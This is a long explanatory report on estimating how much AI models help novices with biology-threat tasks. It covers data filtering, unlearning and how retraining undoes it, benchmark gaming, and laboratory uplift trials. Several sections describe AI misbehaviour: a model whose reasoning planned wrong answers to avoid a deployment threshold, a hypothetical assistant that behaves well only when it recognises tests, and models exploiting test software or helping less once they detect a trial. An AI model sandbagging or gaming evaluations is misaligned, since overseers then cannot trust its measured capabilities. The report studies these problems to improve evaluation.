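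The researchers tested them on the biology part of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its questions cover knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four answers to choose from, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Questions | Unfiltered | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
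| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 that other models answered without seeing the question | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Filtering clearly worked, but the overall score is a poor measure of how well. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46%, and three other language models all found the right answer to 405 questions from the options alone. With the looser filter, the overall score fell by 11.6 points, but about 5.3 of those points came from these 405 questions, on which a right answer is weak evidence of knowledge. The last row is more convincing because both filtered versions scored close to chance when they couldn't compare the options. Filtering did little harm to the average on general tests, which was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9%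 with the looser one.

The filter also matched the test unusually well, because its search terms came from papers in a collection that includes papers Li and colleagues used to write the benchmark questions. The list of terms was broad, so the filter probably removed a lot of other knowledge too, but we can't confirm that from a WMDP score.

Filtering seems to work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because little can be learned about dangerous abilities from models that small. They compared discarding whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. When they removed only the tokens, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained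 with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they discarded whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. If the trend continues, small experiments understate what filtering would do to a leading model.

A developer can't filter the training data of a model it has already trained, so filtering changes the uplift of the next model but not the estimate for the current one. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer has filtered its data. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at what leading developers had published, none gave precise details of what they had filtered, how much, or how they had checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes the same gap in many model cards, the documents that describe released models. Even when a developer gives more detail, the filtering may not have targeted knowledge of weapons. According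 to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer filtered out duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Someone who read only that Beam's data had been filtered for safety might wrongly assume that the model knows less about weapons.

### Unlearning, and how long it lasts

Unlearning is further training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. Unlike filtering, it can be done quickly in response to a worrying trial. Li and colleagues published a method called RMU, or Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, along with the WMDP benchmark. RMU uses two sets of text, one on the topic to forget and one on topics to keep. As a model reads, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. RMU adjusts the model so that its activations for the first set move toward a random pattern,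 while those for the second set stay close to what they were. The model then handles the unwanted topic as if it were noise, and its benchmark score falls.

The knowledge is often easy to restore. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undid earlier methods of this kind. They think it is hard to change a model's internal knowledge deeply after the main stage of training, which would explain why so little further training is needed to recover it.

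An unlearned model can regain knowledge even if no one intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues applied a related method, circuit breaking, to their unfiltered model and then trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The protection quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on sensitive biology did not rise after the same training. Developers and their customers often retrain models for unrelated reasons, so a low uplift estimate for an unlearned model may be far too low after the next routine update.

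Filtering is more durable, though how much more depends on the model and the later training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Later training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63% of the gap between their largest filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so filtering still made a difference, but an estimate made before that training would have been too low. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes a similar problem in image generators, which produced more unsafe pictures after further training on only safe ones.

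These results may be consistent with the Wikipedia experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise facts found in few documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity. Wikipedia articles are also much less similar to the missing biology than one set of protein measurements is to another.

Deliberate retraining is a harder test, and it matters most for open-weight models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* largely withstood 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking versions could withstand. Yet Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of one such run below $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that more steps would cost almost nothing, but argue that good training material could be the main obstacle, since WMDP's questions and datasets cost over $200,000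 to make. That argument is weaker where the material is public, as it mostly is for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues restored their filtered models' lost performance for less than $80 of computing time, although the cost rose with model size.

A more recent method trains against the unwanted knowledge from the start. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of them in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps came one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how much medical text each model later needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At about one billion parameters, the results were:

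| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtering documents and training against the topic | 2.09 million tokens |

Unlearning added little to filtering, while the new method multiplied the number of tokens needed to catch up by about 20. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, so it may grow further with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and a model that catches up at predicting medical text is not necessarily useful to a person with a medical problem.

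### When the score halves and uplift barely moves

A benchmark score and uplift can diverge widely. In the invented trial from the first section, 20 of 100 people succeed without the model and 50 of 100 succeed with it. Suppose the original model scores 80% on a knowledge benchmark, and the developer then filters the training data for a new version that scores 40%.

Suppose 24 of the 30 extra successes came from help with planning, explaining and catching mistakes, which the new model still gives. The other 6 depended on facts the new model lacks. Four of the 6 people affected find the facts online and paste them into the chat, and the other 2 fail.

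| | Original model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 80% | 40% |
| Successes without the model | 20 in 100 | 20 in 100 |
| Successes with the model | 50 in 100 | 48 in 100 |
| Uplift | 30 points | 28 points |

Someone who assumed that uplift falls in proportion to the score would predict 15 points, about half the true figure. A second trial of this size would have an interval of roughly 13 points either side of its result, so a result of 28 would only narrowly rule out 15, and the trial couldn't detect the real change of 2 points.

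O'Brien and colleagues found direct evidence that models can use facts supplied by someone else. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

They also object, fairly, that the model may add little if a person can find the information by searching. The control group in an uplift trial has the internet too, so a fact that anyone can look up contributes nothing to uplift, with or without filtering. But novices often can't understand the technical papers they find. A filtered model can still explain those papers, and only a trial can measure how much that helps.

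A score can also fall because the developer removed knowledge unevenly. In Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, one virus family accounted for about 77.5% of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, among families with enough data to compare. The ability to predict the effects of mutations hardly changed for two other families. The average over all viruses fell significantly, but it would mislead anyone worried about one of those two. Maiwald and colleagues say that their measures are proxies and that nobody has yet worked out how such scores relate to biological risk.

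Developers have an incentive to work mainly on what a test covers. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure, and Wang and Huang adapt their model to AI agents. The same mathematics can describe a developer who wants to reduce dangerous help in two equally important areas when the benchmark covers only one. Suppose the developer gives weight λ (lambda) to the score and 1 − λ to actual safety. If the score rewards the covered area in line with its importance, that area has a total weight of 1 and the other has 1 − λ. With λ = 0.6, the weights are 1 and 0.4. If progress in each area grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the developer does best by dividing effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 and 0.16. The covered area then gets 86% of the effort,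 although an even split would be safest.

Proxies can also overstate uplift. If every route to success depends on one fact, removing it could eliminate uplift while lowering the benchmark score by only one question. O'Brien and colleagues found that training a filtered model on deliberately false biology often raised its scores. They suspect that the false documents made it better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

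### Choosing versions with the same test

A benchmark can become misleading even if nobody trains a model on its questions. Developers produce many versions of a model, test them and keep the ones they like. Each choice adds a little information about the test to the model, including chance details such as which topics came up. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this problem in 2015 under the name adaptive data analysis. The usual statistical guarantees depend on researchers choosing what to test before they see the data, so they can fail when earlier results on the same data guide the choice.

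Suppose a model can answer 40% of all possible questions on a dangerous topic, and gets 80 right on a test of 200. The developer wants a lower score. In each round, it makes a small change that doesn't affect the model's overall knowledge but reshuffles its answers to 20 of the test questions, with a 40% chance of getting each one right. The developer keeps the new version if the score falls and otherwise goes back to the old one. On average, the score is about 35% after ten rounds and roughly 30% after thirty, but the model would still get 40% on new questions.

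Retesting a version once would reveal the problem only if the retest used new questions. Unlike in ordinary regression to the mean, the luck is stored in the model and reappears every time the developer runs the same test. Dwork and colleagues showed that people can safely reuse a test set many more times if they see only limited results with a little noise added.

The developer in this example has done nothing dishonest and may believe that its changes are working, particularly if it doesn't calculate how much scores vary by chance. This omission is common. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also warn about contamination, when test questions end up in the training data. Contamination normally raises scores on tests of ability, but training a model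 to refuse or fail the same questions makes its scores understate its ability.

Deliberate gaming is different because someone knows that the result is false. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from other industries. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and started rejecting them after a later update. An AI developer could similarly train a model to give poor answers whenever a question looks like one from a known test.

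Innocent selection and gaming can produce the same low score, but detecting them takes different evidence. If a developer reports how many versions it tested and how it chose among them, outsiders can estimate the effect of selection. A dishonest developer could falsify that record, so detecting gaming takes questions the developer has never seen. Some cases fall in between, such as Amazon's retest, which used the same framework that had guided its retraining. That was a sensible way to check a known problem, but passing the retest is weaker evidence about unfamiliar scenarios.

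### When the model recognises the test

A model may also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It requires only that training has made the model act as if a low score served some goal, and the model need not be conscious or resentful.

Kovařík and colleagues describe an early case in which Claude 3.7 took a biology test, and the documentation stated that a high score would prevent the model's deployment. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give some wrong answers to stay below the 50% limit. It then reconsidered, noted that this might be a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. The final score was accurate, but the reasoning shows that the model could connect a score with its consequences and plan accordingly.

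A larger test doesn't solve this problem. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a coding assistant with a hidden goal of writing insecure code. If it does so at random 1% of the time, its chance of passing 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a clean record is strong evidence of safety. If it can recognise every test and behaves well in all of them, it is certain to pass, and a clean record is no evidence of safety. Similarly, a model that recognises ability tests and deliberately fails them will get a low score however many questions the tests contain.

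The evidence so far is mostly individual cases. According to Kovařík and colleagues, by mid-2025 released models had sometimes correctly identified evaluations, but did not score particularly well on tests of this awareness. That assessment is probably out of date, because models have improved a great deal since. Ulurmak and Kurban mention cases reported by the evaluation organisation METR, in which leading models exploited the test software or visible test cases instead of completing the task. They rightly treat these as examples under particular conditions, not estimates of how common the behaviour is. Exploiting a test also usually raises a score, while sandbagging lowers it. As described earlier, Anthropic's helpful-only models sometimes underperformed on harmful biology tasks, but leftover refusal training could explain that equally well.

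An uplift trial is less vulnerable than a benchmark to training toward the test. Participants ask questions in their own words over hours or days, make mistakes and change direction, so their conversations look more like ordinary use than benchmark questions do. The model never sees the grading, and to lower the measured uplift it would have to give subtly bad help for a long time without participants noticing and looking elsewhere. Experts are more likely to notice than novices.

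A model may also detect that it is being used in a trial. Everyone in the treatment group may paste in the same unusual assignment, and a request to plan a biological attack from a person with no apparent motive could suggest a test. If the model gives less help as a result, random assignment can't correct the error, because only the treatment group uses the model. Suppose true uplift is 30 points, but the model detects the trial in a fifth of cases and then gives only 5 points of uplift. The trial's estimate will average 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points, however many people take part. Researchers could check for this by taking questions from the participants' conversations, putting them to the same model without the assignment, and having experts compare the answers without knowing which were which.

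## Can an old trial be updated for newer models without being run again?

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive to repeat. The largest so far cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). One of METR's researchers helped lead that trial. By the time its results came out in February 2026, all three companies whose models it tested had released newer ones. Updating the old result would be far cheaper than running the trial again, and its records are detailed enough for researchers to try.

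### Eight weeks without a teacher

The first section mentioned this trial, run by the non-profit Active Site, because it had very few successes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use.

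The trial used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off, so it comes closer to measuring uplift from unprotected models than uplift from the models as deployed. All participants had four hours of general training in using language models before random assignment.

There were five tasks. Three of them, cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, formed a core sequence that stands in for making a virus from its genetic code. The virus was a harmless substitute, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

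| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main outcome, in which four people succeeded with AI and five without it. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, or with AI more than doubling it.

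Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis after the trial that combined all five tasks. It uses the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others, and it allows for some participants being more able than others at everything. It estimates that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range. For the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These results are weak evidence of a modest benefit and fairly good evidence against a very large one.

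The AI group's advantage was clearer in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of cloning. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, with fewer attempts.

METR counts four frontier models that came out during the trial. Participants got two of them, GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. As with the mid-trial update in the first section, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the estimate describes a changing set of models. It can't be used to get a separate figure for GPT-5, because participants had that model for less than a third of the sessions and many were already well into their tasks when it arrived.

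### What forecasters expected, and expect next

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success at the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

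The researchers had planned for even higher rates, 18.8% and 40.4%, so about 75 people per group had seemed enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result surprised the forecasters, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

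The simplest way to update a trial is to ask the same forecasters again. After seeing the results, they gave a median forecast of 7% success in the AI group for a 2026 repeat with newer models, and 11% for a repeat in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is remarkably narrow for a group of 77 people, in which one more success adds 1.3 percentage points. Even if the true rate were 7%, chance would often give a result as low as 4% or as high as 10%.

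These forecasts probably stay too close to the old result, because the forecasters had just learned that their earlier forecasts were too high and had no detailed account of why the AI group failed. If participants failed because they lacked manual skill, newer models might change the result little. If they failed because the model gave wrong advice, newer models might change it more, since developers tend to fix such errors between versions.

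### From 56 workable plans to 29

In November 2026, researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and the think-tank RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis of what the participants had asked the models and what they then did. It concentrates on cloning, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, choose a way to join them, and then do the laboratory work. The two choices need only a computer, so a language model ought to help most with those.

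Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. Under the original coding, 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so 44 people appeared to have had a good plan but failed in the lab work.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. That left 29 with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original coding had implied 12 in 56, or 21%.

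A likely reason, seen in the conversations, is that models from mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice about these choices and handled vague or badly written questions poorly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes and are less sensitive to how people phrase a question.

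This is a good argument that the trial's low uplift was partly due to the limits of 2025 models, and that those limits would matter less with later ones, but it does not yet give a new estimate. The 29 people with a workable plan are a selected group. Some may have found the right approach because they were more careful or persistent, which would also help them at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know whether the others would have failed in the laboratory anyway, and they say the success rate for the hands-on step could have been "as high as" 41%. The sample is also small, and by the usual formula 12 in 29 has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

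The selection could also have the opposite effect. People who found the right approach only in the last week had little time to practise it. With correct advice on the first day, they might have done better than the 29 did.

No one gave the newer models' advice to novices in a laboratory, either. The comparison shows that the advice improved, but any effect on novices' performance is inferred. A full account would also need the same notebook check for the internet group, because model errors reduce uplift only if people without the model make fewer errors or recover from them sooner. Under the original, looser coding, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates.

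Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on laboratory work still poses. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people apply the term "tacit knowledge", meaning know-how that is hard to write down, to too many things. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The cell culture result supports their argument, since 55% of novices succeeded with no AI and no teacher. The virus production results, with success rates of 12% and 18%, support it less. The amateurs they cite as quick learners, such as students in synthetic biology competitions, also mostly had someone to ask.

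### Putting old questions to new models

The quickest way to update a trial is to give a newer model the questions that participants typed and have experts compare its answers with the old model's, without knowing which model wrote which. Real novices wrote these questions, so they leave out details and are confusingly worded in ways that benchmark questions are not. If the old model gave wrong advice in 30 of 60 cases and the new one does so in 5, the advice has changed in a way relevant to the trial's result.

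If a finding is about models alone, repeating the original set-up on newer models can show whether it still holds. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if, on the fitted trend, a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

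| Outcome | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The expired findings were mostly about failures of ability, such as inventing references or miscounting letters. Findings about models' preferences and judgements lasted longer. Wrong advice about cloning is a failure of ability, so one would expect findings about it to expire.

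Uplift also depends on what people do with a model's answers, which replaying old conversations does not reproduce. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. People who used the models more heavily did no better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. A newer model might change some of these habits, for example by asking for a photograph, but the old conversations contain no record of how a novice would respond.

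Replayed conversations also diverge from the originals, because each message after the first depended partly on the previous answer. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day. Suppose each of a new model's answers has a 10% chance of changing what the person would ask next. The chance that the person would still ask the day's last question is then 0.9²², or about 10%. Replaying is therefore most reliable for opening questions and requests that stand alone. To test longer conversations, researchers could have another model play the novice, but they would first have to check that it reproduces the ways people get confused.

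If developers have responded to evaluation results by adding classifiers, researchers updating an old trial must choose whether to test a newer model with or without them. A like-for-like update of Active Site's result requires a new model without classifiers, but researchers who want to update deployed uplift should put their questions to the released system. With Claude Fable 5, a less capable model would then answer the questions about molecular design.

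### Changing one step at a time

A step model makes the missing assumptions visible. It divides a task into stages, estimates the share of people who pass each one, and multiplies. For cloning in the AI group:

60/77 × 33/60 × 29/33 × 12/29 = 12/77, or 16%

The fractions stand for requesting materials, choosing the right DNA, choosing the right method, and succeeding in the laboratory. To update the trial, a researcher replaces the fractions that a newer model would change and keeps the others. If a 2026 model gave everyone who requests materials a workable plan, the second and third fractions would become 1. The updated success rate would then depend on how well the 31 people who originally had a wrong plan would have done in the laboratory.

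| Assumption about the AI group | Successes in 77 | Difference from internet only (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| As observed in 2025 | 12 (16%) | −2 points |
| The 31 all fail at the bench anyway | 12 (16%) | −2 points |
| The 31 succeed half as often as the 29 did | 18 (24%) | +6 points |
| The 31 succeed as often as the 29 did | 25 (32%) | +14 points |
| All 77 get a workable plan and succeed as often as the 29 did | 32 (41%) | +23 points |

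A perfect adviser could therefore raise uplift by anywhere from 0 to 25 points, before accounting for sampling error. The third and fourth rows seem more plausible than the extremes, and they suggest that the old cloning estimate is too low for current models. But the range comes entirely from an assumption about people that can't be checked against the transcripts.

Step models become even less accurate when researchers treat the stages as independent. In the trial, participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core sequence. If success at those two tasks were unrelated, about 3% of the AI group (16% × 18%) and 2% of the internet group (18% × 12%) would have completed it. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks, so multiplying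 the average rates gives estimates that are much too low.

This matters for updates because a newer model may help people pass one stage who would then fail the next. If an improved model doubles the share of people who pass cloning, but the newcomers are weaker at every stage, the share who complete the whole sequence will less than double. Researchers can reduce the problem by following each participant through all the stages and modelling individual ability, as Hong and colleagues did in their Bayesian analysis. But researchers still have to guess how well participants would have done at stages they never reached.

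### A larger gain at the keyboard

Also in February 2026, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models, published a trial with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer, with or without AI. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

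Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternately with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each. The researchers randomly assigned them to these tasks with or without AI. The eight task sets included tests of virology, molecular biology and knowledge of human pathogens, and two sets of longer problems that needed coding. The most demanding took up to 13 hours.

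Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The main ones were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 after it came out halfway through the trial, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices who had never studied the subject did better with AI than experts did with only the internet. The comparison favors the novices a little, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had plenty of time.

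*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The gain of 12 percentage points sounds smaller than the ratio, and most answers were still wrong even with AI. One long virology task may have understated the gain, because all participants received a scientific paper describing the system they needed, while the models did not.

Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI 28% and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Some of the gap between the novices and the models alone is because those models were newer than the ones the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere, and conclude that people were not getting as much help from the AI as it could give.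 A novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one may overrule the model when it is right.

Most participants, 89.6%, reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. This is useful evidence about mid-2025 products, but participants may not have noticed when a model gave a deliberately vague answer, and the test questions were presumably less alarming than the requests of someone building a weapon. The figure should not be applied to 2026, because developers have changed their safeguards since mid-2025.

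### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used largely the same generation of models, so something other than model generation must explain the difference between their ratios of about 1.4 and 4.2.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Where they worked | Laboratory | Computer |
| AI models | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and others | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others |
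| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | In place |
| What counted as success | A physical result that met a standard | A correct answer |
| Ratio with 95% interval | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

Safeguards can't explain the difference between the trials' gains, because the trial with safeguards found the larger one. Part of the explanation is that a person can copy a chatbot's answer into a form but can't copy manual skill. But the reanalysis shows that many people in the AI group also made mistakes in decisions that required no manual skill.

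Repeated attempts may explain some of the rest. Suppose the chance of choosing correctly on a single attempt is 20% without AI and 80% with it, a ratio of 4. If people can try five times and learn whether they were right each time, 67% of those without AI and nearly everyone with it will succeed at least once, so the ratio falls to 1.5. A test question allows one final answer, whereas participants in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and learned something from each. AI might therefore save time in the laboratory more than it changes who eventually succeeds, which is consistent with the six days it saved at cell culture.

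The choice of tasks also matters. Researchers wrote most of the questions in these tests to be hard to answer by searching, which keeps the control group's score low and leaves room for a large ratio. The laboratory tasks were standard techniques with many free tutorials and videos, so a determined beginner with only the internet gets much more help with them.

Neither figure is wrong. Their intervals nearly overlap, and one measures the chance of finishing a physical task while the other measures accuracy on questions. But the same models, with the same benchmark scores, produced quite different uplift in the two settings, so no single formula can update old results by converting benchmark scores into uplift estimates.

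### Scaling by benchmark scores, and a lesson from heart drugs

A formula might still work within one setting. The simplest assumes that people capture a fixed share of the model's advantage over them:

assisted score = unassisted score + *c* × (model's score alone − unassisted score)

In the Scale AI trial, novices scored 5% without models and 17% with them. If the models alone would have scored 45%, participants gained 12 of a possible 40 points, so *c* is 0.3. For a newer model that scores 65% alone, the formula predicts that novices using it will score 5 + 0.3 × 60, or 23%. But *c* depends on people's habits as much as on the model. If users have learned to trust good answers and *c* has risen to 0.6, they will score 41%, and the predicted uplift of 18 points will be half the true uplift.

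Researchers could instead fit a line through the results of past trials to estimate a newer model's uplift, but with only a few trials the estimate is very uncertain. Suppose models that scored 40% and 60% on a benchmark gave uplifts of 10 and 20 points, each with an interval of ±13 points. A straight line predicts an uplift of 30 points for a model that scores 80%, with an interval of about ±29 points, even if the true relationship is linear.

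Medicine has long made this kind of substitution, sometimes with harmful results. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, as blood pressure does for strokes. It makes trials shorter and cheaper. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose results appeared in 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

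The irregular beats really did predict death among patients nobody had treated. That didn't make them a good guide to the effect of a drug, which could suppress the beats and harm the heart in some other way. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once you know the surrogate's value, knowing which treatment the patient had should give you no further information about the outcome. For uplift, the equivalent condition is

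P(success | benchmark score, developer response) = P(success | benchmark score)

Updating an old trial this way assumes that two models with the same score help people equally, whatever their developers did to produce that score. This is plausible for successive models that a developer has simply made more capable, because the same general improvement raises both the score and the help people get. It is not plausible when the developer targets the dangerous ability itself. Filtering the training data, covered in the previous section, can lower the score more than it lowers the help people get, because users can supply the missing facts themselves. Adding a classifier can do the opposite, because the score of the model without it keeps rising while ordinary users may get less help than before.

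Better tools can also change how much uplift a given model score implies, and METR points out that outside developers may need months to build them around a new model. If a tool guides a novice through an experiment and asks for a photograph at each stage, uplift could rise sharply with no change in the model's score.

The exact link between scores and uplift mattered less when models did worse than experts, because developers could use low benchmark scores to rule out uplift. METR notes that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and Active Site's participants had access to o3. A high score has therefore already coincided with little measurable uplift in the lab. To learn when that changes, researchers need new trials to compare with the scores, and METR suggests running them about twice a year.

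In medicine, the best evidence that a surrogate predicts the real outcome comes from many trials that measured both, with different treatments. Equivalent evidence for uplift would have to include models whose developers had filtered data or removed knowledge, because the link between surrogate and outcome is most doubtful for those models. None of the public trials discussed here includes such a model.

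### Novices or experts?

Both trials recruited novices, which some people who work on biological risk think is the wrong group to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they benefit from a new ability before novices do. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial may learn of the danger only after experts have had the same help for a year or more. Past attackers also tended to be trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had scientists with graduate degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States to a researcher in the army's biodefence programme.

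The reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose a country has 100 million adults without training in biology and 100,000 experts, and one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass death. On average, that gives 100 dangerous novices and 0.1 dangerous experts.

The threat from each group depends on its members' chances of success as well as their numbers. Suppose the expected number of attempted attacks is 0.1 by experts and 100 by novices. If an expert has a 1 in 10 chance of success and a novice a 1 in 100,000 chance, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 from experts and 0.001 from novices, so experts are the larger threat. If AI then doubles the experts' chance and raises the novices' to 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises to 0.02 from experts and 0.1 from novices, so novices become the larger threat. In this invented example, the change depends on an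 improvement among novices that a trial with 77 people per group could not detect.

Expert trials therefore make more sense as an early warning, and novice trials for measuring how widely the danger has spread. Expert trials are harder to run because, as METR notes, experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. METR urges researchers to start piloting them now. Anthropic's trials with doctoral biologists are a start, but they tested written plans, and no published trial discussed here put experts in a laboratory with AI.

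A finding of little uplift probably also goes out of date sooner when the participants were novices than when they were experts. An expert who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can often discard it and lose only a little time, while a novice may spend two weeks following it. As models make fewer such mistakes, that alone should help novices more than experts. If so, the Active Site trial, which tested novices, is the one that most needs to be run again.

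## What should a trial compare against when other models and users change too?

In the 2025 Active Site trial, the control group had only the internet. Many people who might attempt the kind of project the trial tested now use a chatbot, so a repeat could instead give the control group the developer's previous model or the best rival model already available. This choice of baseline can change the uplift estimate by more than a new model does.

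### Ten points at a time

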